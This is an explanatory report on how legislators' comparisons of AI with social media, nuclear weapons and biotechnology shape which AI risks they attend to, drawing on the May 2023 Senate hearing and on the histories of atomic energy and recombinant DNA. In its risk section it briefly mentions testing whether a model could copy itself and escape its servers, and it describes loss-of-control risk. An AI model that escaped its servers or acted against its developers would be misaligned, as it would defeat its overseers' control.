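# How Comparisons with Earlier Technologies Shape Which AI Risks Legislators Attend To

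## Background: hearings, risks and comparisons

Legislators often reason about artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with a technology they already know, such as social media, nuclear weapons, biotechnology or the early internet. People remember each of these for different harms, so the choice of comparison could affect which AI harms a legislature looks into and which it passes over. It is an open question whether this happens in practice and whether it amounts to distortion, meaning a shift in attention that the comparison itself causes and that evidence about AI does not justify.

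One example is a United States Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law met for nearly three hours to discuss rules for AI. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators as present. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI.

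Blumenthal opened by warning that Congress had failed to act in time on social media. A few minutes later Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb. Later that morning, speakers also drew comparisons with early cell phones, the automobile, Photoshop and a faulty ladder.

### Analogies, reference classes and frames

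An analogy applies conclusions about a known case (the source) to a new one (the target) because the two are alike in some respects. Altman used one when Hawley asked about AI and the manipulation of voters. He said that when Photoshop first appeared, doctored images fooled people for a while, until they learned that a picture might be fake. AI, he said, would be "like that, but on steroids". Photoshop is the source and AI-generated persuasion is the target. Altman treated them as alike in two ways: both produce convincing fakes, and the public can learn to be wary of both. The second similarity supports the fairly reassuring conclusion that people will adapt.

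The comparison with Photoshop leaves out other features of AI. Photoshop does not hold a conversation or adjust itself to the person looking at the picture, and Altman granted that this difference would call for regulation and responsible companies as well as public education. Photoshop also does not write software or take actions on the internet, so someone who thought about AI only by comparing it to Photoshop would have no particular reason to ask about either ability.

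The features an analogy leaves out can decide the outcome of a dispute. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of AI metaphors and their uses in policy, describes a dispute over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Artists suing the companies behind them called the systems sophisticated collage tools that hold compressed copies of their work. Critics of the suit replied that the systems store no such copies and are better compared to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Copying is the obvious issue under the collage analogy, but the inspector analogy makes it hard to see what anyone has copied, and copyright law then seems either not to apply or to permit the training.

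The same review collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon, electricity and a pollutant. It uses "analogy" and "metaphor" more or less interchangeably, on the grounds that people process them similarly. It argues more broadly that such comparisons help determine which effects of a technology reach the regulatory agenda. Early debates about nanotechnology, for instance, drew heavily on asbestos and genetically modified organisms. The review is good evidence that these comparisons are common and that their users draw policy conclusions from them, but it is harder to establish from a catalog how much a comparison influences a legislature.

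A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case, and from which they draw expectations about it. It differs from an analogy in relying on what usually happened across many cases rather than on the details of one. When discussing jobs, Altman and Marcus disagreed about whether AI belongs in the same reference class as earlier technologies. Altman placed AI within a long run of technological change in which machines ended some jobs and people found better ones. Marcus agreed that new technologies had always brought new professions, but expected AI to be different, at least in the long run. More historical evidence would not have settled the disagreement, since both men accepted the same history. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, had raised the general question in his opening remarks when he asked whether AI is a quantitative or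 a qualitative change in technology.

A frame is broader than an analogy. It is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some of its features and leaves others out. An analogy is one way to frame an issue, and a headline is another. Senator Josh Hawley's office put election integrity and company liability in the title of its same-day press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), without needing a comparison with an earlier technology.

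### Four kinds of risk

Misinformation risk is harm from false, manipulated or addictive content that AI produces or spreads. Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the hearing that she and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and that the draft sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Labor risk is harm from job loss, lower wages or worse work caused by AI. Hawley said IBM was potentially laying off 7,800 people because of AI.

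Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making weapons. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing law, and Altman's answers included the ability to help create novel biological agents. Loss-of-control risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that act against the wishes of their developers and users and that nobody can readily stop. Altman told Senator John Kennedy that OpenAI had looked at whether a model could copy itself and escape from the computers it runs on.

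These categories overlap. Blumenthal's opening list of harms included voice cloning and impersonation fraud, which can be classed as misinformation for their content or as misuse for their intent. The four categories also leave out some of the senators' concerns. Senator Alex Padilla asked about bias and about how well AI serves people who use languages other than English. Senator Marsha Blackburn spent most of her time on privacy and on whether companies could train models on songwriters' work without consent, and Senator Cory Booker worried about a few companies controlling the whole field. Bias, privacy and concentration of power overlap with the four risks in places (personal data can make manipulation more effective, for example), but none fits entirely within them. A researcher who counts risks has to decide whether and how to count such passages, and the decision changes the totals.

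### Who decides what a hearing is about

The formal purpose of every congressional hearing is to gather information for a committee. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a short guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sorts hearings into four types. Legislative hearings concern bills or possible bills, oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. Although the May 2023 session had "oversight" in its title, it was closest to a legislative hearing, which a committee may hold before anyone has introduced a bill. Blumenthal called it the first of a series intended to write the rules of AI.

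A committee chair controls the schedule and agenda. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), whether a hearing is held depends on factors such as the issue's national salience, presidential initiatives, the interests of the chair and other members, and how much the policy matters to constituents and interest groups. Senators and their staff also decide beforehand which points they want to make. Hearings therefore serve partly to gather information and partly to make a case in public.

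Witnesses testify by invitation. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service notes in its guide to arranging witnesses that they may invite people who hold only one. The minority party can insist on a day with witnesses of its own choosing, but it seldom invokes this right formally because the two parties usually agree on the list. In May 2023 two of the three witnesses came from companies that build AI, and the third, Marcus, had founded AI companies himself. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings that the subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and argues that senators adopted the industry's ways of talking about AI, sometimes dropping the qualifications. The choice of witnesses also affects which comparisons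 enter the discussion, because witnesses bring their own (Altman made his own comparison with the printing press and another with Photoshop).

Committee jurisdiction also affects which risks legislators address. Senate Rule XXV assigns subjects to committees in broad terms, and as the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* explains, several committees can claim different parts of one large subject. AI is one such subject. On the morning of the Judiciary hearing, Padilla was going back and forth between it and a Homeland Security Committee hearing on the use of AI in government. Klobuchar, who also chaired the Rules Committee, said she would concentrate on election misinformation because that was part of her job there. Blumenthal sat on the Armed Services Committee and called the threats to national security "very real and urgent", but the Judiciary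 subcommittee would not deal with them that day.

A senator's question can thus come from a committee assignment rather than from a comparison with an earlier technology. *Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate 2006) traced congressional attention to biotechnology over thirty years and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active on it than committees with narrow ones. King (1994) used House Commerce Committee hearings from 1947 to 1990 to argue that committees gain jurisdiction gradually, through precedents about where bills are sent, rather than through formal rule changes. If King is right, committees have a reason to hold hearings on a technology that is not yet under any committee's jurisdiction, simply to gain jurisdiction over it.

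Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days, though the printed volume can take much longer. The volume for the May 2023 hearing is dated 2024. The spoken remarks fill the first 56 pages. Prepared statements, written questions and answers, and letters from outside groups follow. A report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organization, then starts on page 190 and runs for more than 1,200 pages. A word count of the whole volume would mostly measure that report. The plain-text edition omits the appendix, so a count based on it would miss the written answers.

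Larger collections also have gaps. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled *CoCoHD*, a collection of records from 32,697 hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. They found that the government's index had inconsistent committee names and no usable information on subcommittees, and they warn that a transcript can take months or years to appear. They could get no transcripts from 2021 or 2022 for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If attention appears to fall in the most recent years of such a collection, the cause may only be late transcripts.

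### What legislators say, believe and enact

Attention share is the fraction of coded risk passages in a hearing, speech or set of laws that concern one kind of risk. Coding a passage means assigning it to a category. Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of harms from generative AI "even in its current form": loss of jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of personal behavior, manipulation of personal opinions, and the degradation of free elections. If each item counts as one passage and the last three are coded as misinformation, then misinformation has a share of three fifths, and labor and privacy have one fifth each. If the coder has no category for privacy and drops that item, misinformation rises to three quarters and labor to one quarter. Misuse and loss of control have a share of zero in both cases. Minutes earlier, Marcus had said that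 the hearing had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

Five items from one senator can only illustrate the calculation, particularly because Hawley had limited the list to present-day AI. A real study needs many passages, a rule for where each one begins and ends, and a rule for passages that could be coded two ways. Leach, for example, coded statements of one to six lines by theme. Blumenthal's remarks show why ambiguous passages need a rule. He quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". The quotation is about loss of control, but Blumenthal's interpretation is about labor. Marcus told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear.

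Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) treat hearings as an output of a legislature's attention to issues, which is reasonable because committee time is scarce. But what senators attend to in a hearing may differ from what they believe. Staff often draft senators' questions and talking points, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading an introduction written by ChatGPT, which dwelt on personal data, disinformation and inequality. Senators may also have concerns that they barely mention in public. Blumenthal referred to frequent classified briefings on AI and national security, and said, after bringing up private talks with Altman, that the dangers of more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciate. He gave each subject a few sentences in a hearing of almost three hours.

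What is said in hearings is even less closely tied to what becomes law. No rule requires a committee to approve a bill after a hearing, or to base a bill on what the witnesses said. Research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy* found that hearings are now much less likely to concern legislation than they were in the 1980s, and more likely to explore a problem in general terms. A comparison could therefore dominate a year of hearings on AI without changing any statute, and someone who only counted laws would miss it.

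## Political theory: how a comparison could redirect attention

The fullest account of how comparisons affect political decisions comes from research on war. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied the American decisions to bomb North Vietnam in February 1965 and to commit large numbers of ground troops that July. He interviewed senior officials, read newly declassified documents, and concluded that officials had used historical analogies to work out what to do as well as to defend their choices afterwards.

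According to Khong, an analogy can help a decision-maker decide what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what response to consider. It can also help them judge whether that response is likely to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

In 1965, officials compared Vietnam most often to the Korean War. Anyone who saw Vietnam as a second Korea saw a communist North attacking its southern neighbor, with American credibility at stake. American troops had saved South Korea, so sending them again seemed right and likely to work. The comparison was also a warning, because China had joined the Korean War when American forces neared its border. That warning matters for Khong's argument because anti-communism alone could explain why the United States went to war in Vietnam, but fear of another Chinese intervention also explains why President Lyndon Johnson escalated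 gradually and rejected heavier bombing.

Officials also invoked Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. The French defeat was a reason to stay out of Vietnam, but it had little influence on Johnson. Drawing on cognitive psychology, Khong attributes such failures to people's tendency to pick a past case for its surface similarities and then hold on to it when contrary evidence arrives.

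Khong's six tasks also apply to a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, recommends comparing AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, and likens the present rush of investment to the start of the nuclear age. A legislator who adopts the nuclear comparison sees a contest between states over a decisive technology, with national survival at stake. The natural response is to limit access to key materials and negotiate treaties. That response looks to have a fair chance of success, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Releasing a powerful model to the public seems morally close to publishing a bomb design, and the main danger is a rival that cheats. This legislator will have many questions about China, terrorists and computer chips, but the comparison gives them no reason to ask about layoffs.

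It is harder to predict which lesson someone will draw from a source case. Hornstein (2021) uses Khong's work in *Afghanistanization* to describe two opposite lessons that Americans took from Vietnam, which were to get out of such wars or to fight them without restraint. Korea is similarly ambiguous. The officials Khong studied treated it as a reason to intervene, but a Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors describes it as the quagmire that opponents of escalation wanted to avoid. Similarly, one senator might conclude from nuclear history that the United States must build AI first, and another that it needs an arms control treaty.

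### Reasons or excuses

On the rival view, leaders decide first and find an analogy later. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) argues that this has become more common since the start of the "War on Terror", with politicians choosing analogies for their ideological usefulness. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents compared the war to Vietnam. An article in The Strategist, *Another Munich crisis?*, goes further and suggests that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already.

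Private records help separate the two views, since officials have less need to perform in private. Mumford himself cites a National Security Council meeting the day after the September 11, 2001 attacks, at which President George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, which he considered the wrong analogy. In *Pearl Harbor in Reverse*, Tierney gives an example from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when George Ball, a senior State Department official, told colleagues that a surprise strike on Cuba would be like Pearl Harbor and not the conduct expected of the United States. Tierney calls this a moral analogy, and it matches the fifth of Khong's tasks. Private use is not conclusive, though, because officials also try to persuade each other in private.

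Congressional hearings are much weaker evidence than these records. Senators speak for an audience, and a comparison they use may have come from their staff or from a witness. If a senator mentions social media because they already worry about elections, the worry led to the comparison. The remark could still influence other senators, journalists or the staff who plan the next hearing. But a comparison redirects attention only if attention would have gone to different risks without it, and a transcript alone cannot show that.

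Khong's evidence also concerns comparisons between wars. *Thinking Through Historical Analogies*, a study of how people made sense of the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes such comparisons within a domain from comparisons across domains. An example of the second kind is a governor's remark that ventilators were to the pandemic what bombs were to the Second World War. Comparing AI with a reactor or a virus also crosses domains. Such comparisons have fewer literal similarities to draw on, so Khong's results may not fully apply to them.

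### Policy images and committees

Khong's theory explains how an individual reaches a decision, but a legislature is a large group with a division of labor. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) set out a theory of how a legislature's attention moves in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). The book follows eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and auto safety.

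Baumgartner and Jones's central concept is the policy image, the common public understanding of an issue, which affects whom people consider competent to decide it. Every policy has several possible images, but they argue that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. The image is linked to the venue, the institution that makes the decisions, such as a committee, agency or court. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that a policy monopoly results when one group of institutions controls an issue and a widely accepted image supports its control. Outsiders stay away because the issue looks technical, dull or already solved.

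Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such a monopoly. In 1955, Americans expected reactors to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Congress had given the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy exclusive jurisdiction over civilian and military nuclear matters. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that people have described it as one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. Environmental questions got little attention while the people in charge saw their job as promoting scientific progress.

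Critics who lose inside a monopoly have an incentive to look for a friendlier venue. To be heard there, they have to describe the issue as that venue's business, for example by presenting a reactor as a hazard to its neighbors instead of a source of cheap power. If the venue takes up the issue, it gives the critics a platform, more people adopt the new image, and other venues then have grounds to claim part of the issue. Two decades after the optimism of 1955, Americans had come to see nuclear power as dangerous. Congress divided most of the Joint Committee's civilian work among other committees and abolished it in August 1977.

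The accident at the Three Mile Island plant happened in March 1979, so it cannot have started this change. Rising construction costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed to the industry's decline, along with the new image. To account for such other causes, Baumgartner and Jones collected what they called "reality checks", data on the social or economic problem that each policy was meant to address.

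Their theory suggests a second way for a comparison to redirect attention, even if every senator reasons well. Comparing AI with social media makes it look like a matter for the Judiciary and Commerce committees. Comparing it with nuclear weapons brings in Armed Services and Foreign Relations, and comparing it with new medicines brings in the health committee. Each committee then asks about the harms it usually handles. The influence can also run the other way. King's work suggests that a committee that wants jurisdiction over AI has a motive to favor whichever comparison strengthens its claim. Unlike nuclear power, AI has never had a single controlling committee. Different committees can hold different images of it at the same time, so a change in one image may have less overall effect than the end of nuclear power's monopoly did.

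### Two catalogs of comparisons

Policy images can come from many sources besides earlier technologies. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas sorts 55 analogies into five groups. They concern what AI is (software, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (an advisor, a substitute for labor) and what side effects it has (legal uncertainty, catastrophic risk).

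Maas argues that comparisons have effects at five stages. They influence which technologies people invent and fund, which consequences researchers study, which issues reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame those issues, and how legislatures and courts fit a technology into the law. In one of his cases, which resembles the story of the Joint Committee, the American military described the internet for over a decade as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and this supported the creation of a new institution, US Cyber Command. In another, calling AI a "product" makes product safety law look sufficient, although such law does little about risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

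A hearing can directly reveal only the agenda and framing stages. The research stage also matters, because a witness can only cite studies that somebody has thought to do.

Maas also lists what each analogy emphasizes to policymakers. He associates the analogy of AI as a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, with geopolitical effects, races between states and proliferation. He lists loss of control under a different analogy, AI as a driver of catastrophic risk. So a coder should not assume that a senator who mentions the atom bomb is worried about AI escaping control. The list has no separate entries for social media or biotechnology, so it cannot serve as a ready-made coding scheme for comparisons with earlier technologies.

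*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a more general catalog. Stone sorted 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database of metaphors in ordinary language, checked the groups against 82 studies of political language, and arrived at 49 frames. These include war, game, machine and journey, with narrower versions such as the race. The war frame implies an opponent and a loser, which can convey how serious a problem is but can also justify extreme measures. The race frame stresses speed and tends to leave out the long-term consequences of winning, because a race ends at the finish line.

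Stone notes that speakers can combine these two frames into an arms race. This helps in interpreting comparisons with nuclear history, because a senator who talks about an arms race and one who talks about inspections use different frames for the same source case. The typology has had little testing, and Stone leaves to future work whether two people would sort the same metaphors the same way. The frames also do not come from texts about AI, so they do not show how often legislators use each one.

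### What each comparison should bring out

If people apply what they know about an earlier technology to AI, comparing the two should draw attention to the risks that depend on the earlier technology's best-known features, and less to risks that depend on features it lacks. The table compares four technologies on five features that affect risk.

| Feature | Social media | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | AI |
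|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | A new service can reach millions of people in months | Slow: nine states have weapons after eight decades | Methods spread over years; a pathogen can spread in weeks | Anyone can copy a released model within hours |
| Physical chokepoint | Hardly any | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Partial: laboratories and suppliers of DNA | Advanced chips for training; few limits once a model is public |
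| State or private control | Private companies | States control weapons; states and licensed companies run reactors | Companies, universities and public laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| Intent needed for harm | No | Usually for weapons; not for reactor accidents | No: leaks can harm as well as attacks | No |
| Ability to act by itself | Little: it ranks and recommends content | None | Organisms reproduce and evolve but do not plan | Growing: systems carry out tasks with little supervision |

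The entries on materials follow *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure behind nuclear fission with how cheaply AI models spread after release. Biotechnology falls in between. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens as cheaper, more available and easier to misuse than atomic energy. For the last row, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet point out in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that AI systems already screen job applicants and execute financial trades with minimal human involvement. They call the habit of treating AI as one more platform, product or piece of infrastructure an "analogy trap".

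Social media is privately run, spreads fast and harms people unintentionally. Comparing AI with it should therefore draw legislators' attention to misinformation risk, particularly addictive content and election falsehoods. Legislators would have less reason to think about biological weapons, and little reason to think about a system that acts on its own, since a social media feed only shows people content.

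The nuclear comparison should draw legislators' attention to misuse risk, because people remember the weapons and the few states that hold them. Its effect on attention to loss-of-control risk is less certain. Nuclear war is the standard example of an irreversible disaster, so the comparison may prepare legislators to take other disasters seriously. But a bomb cannot resist the people who built it, and the obvious nuclear remedy, guarding the material, works for AI only while AI depends on scarce chips.

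Comparisons with biotechnology should also draw attention to misuse. Of the three technologies, biotechnology is the closest analogy for loss of control, because an organism can escape from a laboratory and multiply on its own. None of the three is known for putting people out of work, so if comparisons do guide attention, legislators should raise labor risk mainly when they compare AI with other technologies, such as steam power or electricity.

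These predictions depend on a short list of features and would change with a different list. Adding "affects children", for example, would strengthen the link between social media and misinformation risk as defined here. Legislators may also remember events better than features, so one scandal or accident could influence their attention more than all the features in the table.

### Distortion and the missing baseline

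Suppose the share of coded passages about loss-of-control risk falls from 20 to 10 percent after senators begin comparing AI with social media. The comparison may have led them to neglect the risk or to stop overemphasizing it. Calling the change a distortion requires a baseline for the share of attention that the evidence about AI would justify.

Expert risk assessments are an obvious candidate, but they are hard to convert into shares of attention. In an invented case with two risks, misinformation is certain to do one unit of harm, and a loss of control would do 1,000 units. If experts put the chance of losing control at 1 percent, its expected harm is 10 units, and a legislature that divided its attention in proportion to expected harm would give it 91 percent. If they put the chance at 0.01 percent, the expected harm is 0.1 units and the share falls to 9 percent. A disagreement of less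 than one percentage point can therefore reverse the ranking. The calculation also assumes that attention should follow expected harm, but a legislature might reasonably favor problems it knows how to solve.

The history of nuclear power also shows why expert opinion is a difficult baseline for judging whether attention is distorted. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, found that most scientific experts remained strong supporters of nuclear energy while public opposition grew. Measured against those experts' views, the new attention to its dangers would count as distortion. Yet knowing how reactors work does not settle how much risk the people living near one should accept. Expert opinion on AI may also depend on the comparisons under study. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the nuclear analogy is common in academic and policy writing, and nuclear models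 appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. Testing a senator's nuclear comparison against the views of experts who reason from the same comparison would be partly circular.

Counting recorded harms avoids that circularity, and databases of AI incidents make it possible. Counts work best for harms that are frequent and similar in size, such as deaths on the road. They give little weight to a harm that has so far been rare or small, however severe it could become. They also miss gradual harms. A company that stops hiring junior staff may never appear in a database, because there is no dated incident to record, as there is with a faked video. Since journalists supply many of the reports, the record also partly reflects what the public was already paying attention to.

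The remaining candidate does not rely on any correct level of attention. If attention shifts soon after a comparison becomes popular, and no new information about AI has arrived, the comparison is a plausible cause. But periods without AI news are rare, and outsiders cannot be sure what legislators have learned, because some receive classified briefings. Even a clear result would show only that the comparison had an effect, not that the effect was harmful. A good analogy can improve attention by making people notice evidence they had ignored for years.

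Because there is no agreed baseline, people with opposite concerns both complain of distortion. Some think familiar comparisons hide what is new about AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that the platform analogy directs regulators to violations of individual rights and leaves out AI systems as actors with power of their own. Their concern is wider than loss of control, but their argument applies to it because someone who thinks of AI as a feed or a tool will not ask whether it might disobey. Others say that talk of powerful future systems draws attention away from harm people are suffering now. Maas records a version of this complaint, in which "hype" about AI serves as a smokescreen for social problems and the poor treatment of the workers behind the technology.

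The first group relies mainly on forecasts and the second on records, and both have good reasons. Laws take years to write and some harms are irreversible, so waiting for a full record could mean acting too late to prevent them. Present harms, however, have identifiable victims, and a legislature can check whether its remedy has worked. Forecasts are much harder to check, and companies may benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful. The dispute is also partly about whether the two concerns compete. Hearing time is limited, but requiring companies to report serious incidents could help with both.

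The claim that a comparison distorts legislators' attention is most convincing when it moves their attention away from a risk that is serious according to both forecasts and records. If forecasts and records disagree, it is safer to say only that the comparison redirected attention.

### Checking a comparison: swine flu in 1976

One can judge how carefully someone used a comparison even without an agreed baseline. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a method for this in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which War on the Rocks describes as a response to the haphazard use of history behind the policy failures of their era. They advised officials to first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, then list the similarities and differences between the present and past cases, and only then discuss what to do.

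One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. Early that year, an outbreak of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, killed a young soldier. Laboratory tests found a type of virus that scientists linked to the pandemic of 1918, in which about 546,000 more Americans died than would normally have died. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress quickly funded it. In August, after a mysterious outbreak of pneumonia in Philadelphia raised fears that swine flu was back, Congress also made the government liable for claims over the vaccine. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and in December the government stopped the program because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

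The outbreak resembled the 1918 pandemic in that the virus seemed related, passed from person to person, and had killed someone young and healthy. But there were important differences, since the outbreak had not spread beyond the base and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that often follows influenza. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were more recent comparisons, and *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* describes them as far less devastating than that of 1918.

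Some experts also relied on a reference class of past pandemics. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006), two insiders, recall that the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in February 1976 that influenza pandemics occur every 11 years. This supposed cycle rested on only a few cases, and by 2005 newspapers were reporting that 37 years had passed since the last pandemic. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006) regrets not rereading an old lecture on influenza during the episode and thinks that unanswered questions about the 1918 pandemic should temper plans for later ones.

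A list of differences could have made clear to Ford that nobody knew how severe the disease would be, though not whether a pandemic was coming. The plan combined the decision to manufacture the vaccine with the decision to give it to people before the virus had spread, and the uncertainty about severity was a reason to separate them. No pandemic came, but that does not prove that preparing for one was a mistake.

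For AI, the list of differences is the most useful part of the exercise. A senator who compares AI with social media could list private ownership, rapid spread and weak federal law as similarities. The differences would include writing software and taking actions, which Altman's Photoshop comparison also left out, and doing work that people are paid for. These differences lead to questions about misuse, loss of control and jobs. The method depends on the honesty of whoever writes the list, since an advocate can leave out inconvenient differences. A committee could reduce that problem by asking witnesses who disagree to write separate lists.

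## Legislative history: what Congress did with earlier new technologies

Congress had to decide what to do about new and poorly understood technologies several times before AI. It left long records on atomic energy, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and the internet, which show what legislators worried about and what they compared each technology with. People now draw lessons for AI from these episodes, but sometimes misdescribe what happened.

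### Atomic energy

In October 1945, President Harry Truman told Congress that atomic energy was "a new force too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas". With no accepted precedent, legislators thought about the whole field in terms of the bomb and argued mainly about who should control it. The War Department backed a bill that many Manhattan Project scientists thought would leave the military in charge. Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a civilian commission instead, and Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

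The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, gave it ownership of nearly all fissionable material, and set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The Act also made almost all information about atomic weapons and reactors secret from the moment someone produced it. Passing such information to a foreign country could carry the death penalty. Senators tightened these provisions after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. They mainly feared a form of misuse risk, that a hostile country would get the bomb.

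The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949 despite American secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses two studies skeptical of secrecy. One documents how Soviet spying undermined security at the Manhattan Project, and the other argues that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation needs.

Reactor accidents got much less attention from Congress, though experts worried about them early. The 1946 Act allowed the commission to make rules to protect health, and in 1947 the commission formed a reactor safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own and run licensed reactors, gave the commission the job of promoting the industry as well as regulating it. By then supporters were presenting the reactor as a new kind of power station and reassuring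 people that it could not explode like an atomic bomb. That was true, but the comparison left out the main danger, which is that a reactor overheats and releases radioactive material.

In 1957, Congress learned from an Atomic Energy Commission study that the worst accident at a large nuclear plant could kill an estimated 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had no record of past accidents to use in setting premiums. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability to $560 million per accident and had the government cover most of that sum. The Act also made the reports of the commission's reactor safety committee public, but its main purpose was to keep investors from leaving. Reactor safety became a leading concern in Congress only in the 1970s, and an independent safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opened in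 January 1975.

Atomic energy was a model of early control for weapons and materials, but the delay on reactor safety lasted more than 28 years. The comparison with the bomb explains at most part of that delay. The Atomic Energy Commission had a duty to promote reactors, which gave it reasons to play down their dangers, and the Joint Committee's monopoly kept critics out.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists join genes from different organisms and copy them inside bacteria. In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone some experiments, including ones that could spread antibiotic resistance. About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger.

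The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this idea into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned some experiments. They borrowed heavily from the practices of laboratories that already handled dangerous microbes. Critics preferred a more alarming comparison. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, for instance, likened the new power over genes to the splitting of the atom.

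Both comparisons were compatible with worry about an organism escaping and spreading, and that risk got attention while deliberate misuse got little. The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons program that would apply genetic engineering to pathogens, and outsiders learned its scale only around 1990.

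The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound researchers with federal grants, but companies could ignore them. Some cities were unwilling to leave regulation to the NIH. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard in the summer of 1976 and passed its own ordinance the next winter. In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission and would have let states and cities keep stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers wanted to have the existing federal health department regulate the research and to make it hard for states and cities to go further.

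Scientific societies used new evidence to lobby against the bills, especially against Kennedy's commission. Specialists in infectious disease reported during 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes researchers put into it. Other experiments suggested that bacteria could produce similar gene combinations in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for the bill that September, and Rogers's bill stalled in the House Commerce Committee. A narrower proposal in 1978 would have temporarily extended the guidelines to industry, but neither chamber voted on it. The NIH relaxed its rules that December.

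Scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, but their voluntary pause lasted only until a federal agency attached conditions to its grants, and those conditions worked under the threat of a statute. The usual lesson, that scientists governed themselves and Congress could stay out, is therefore about half right. The bills failed partly because researchers lobbied for their own freedom and partly because the danger looked smaller than it had in 1974. The second reason matters in judging whether attention was distorted, because attention to escaping organisms fell after evidence about them arrived. Attention should respond to evidence in this way, although much of this evidence came from people with an interest in the result.

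### Nanotechnology and the memory of genetically modified food

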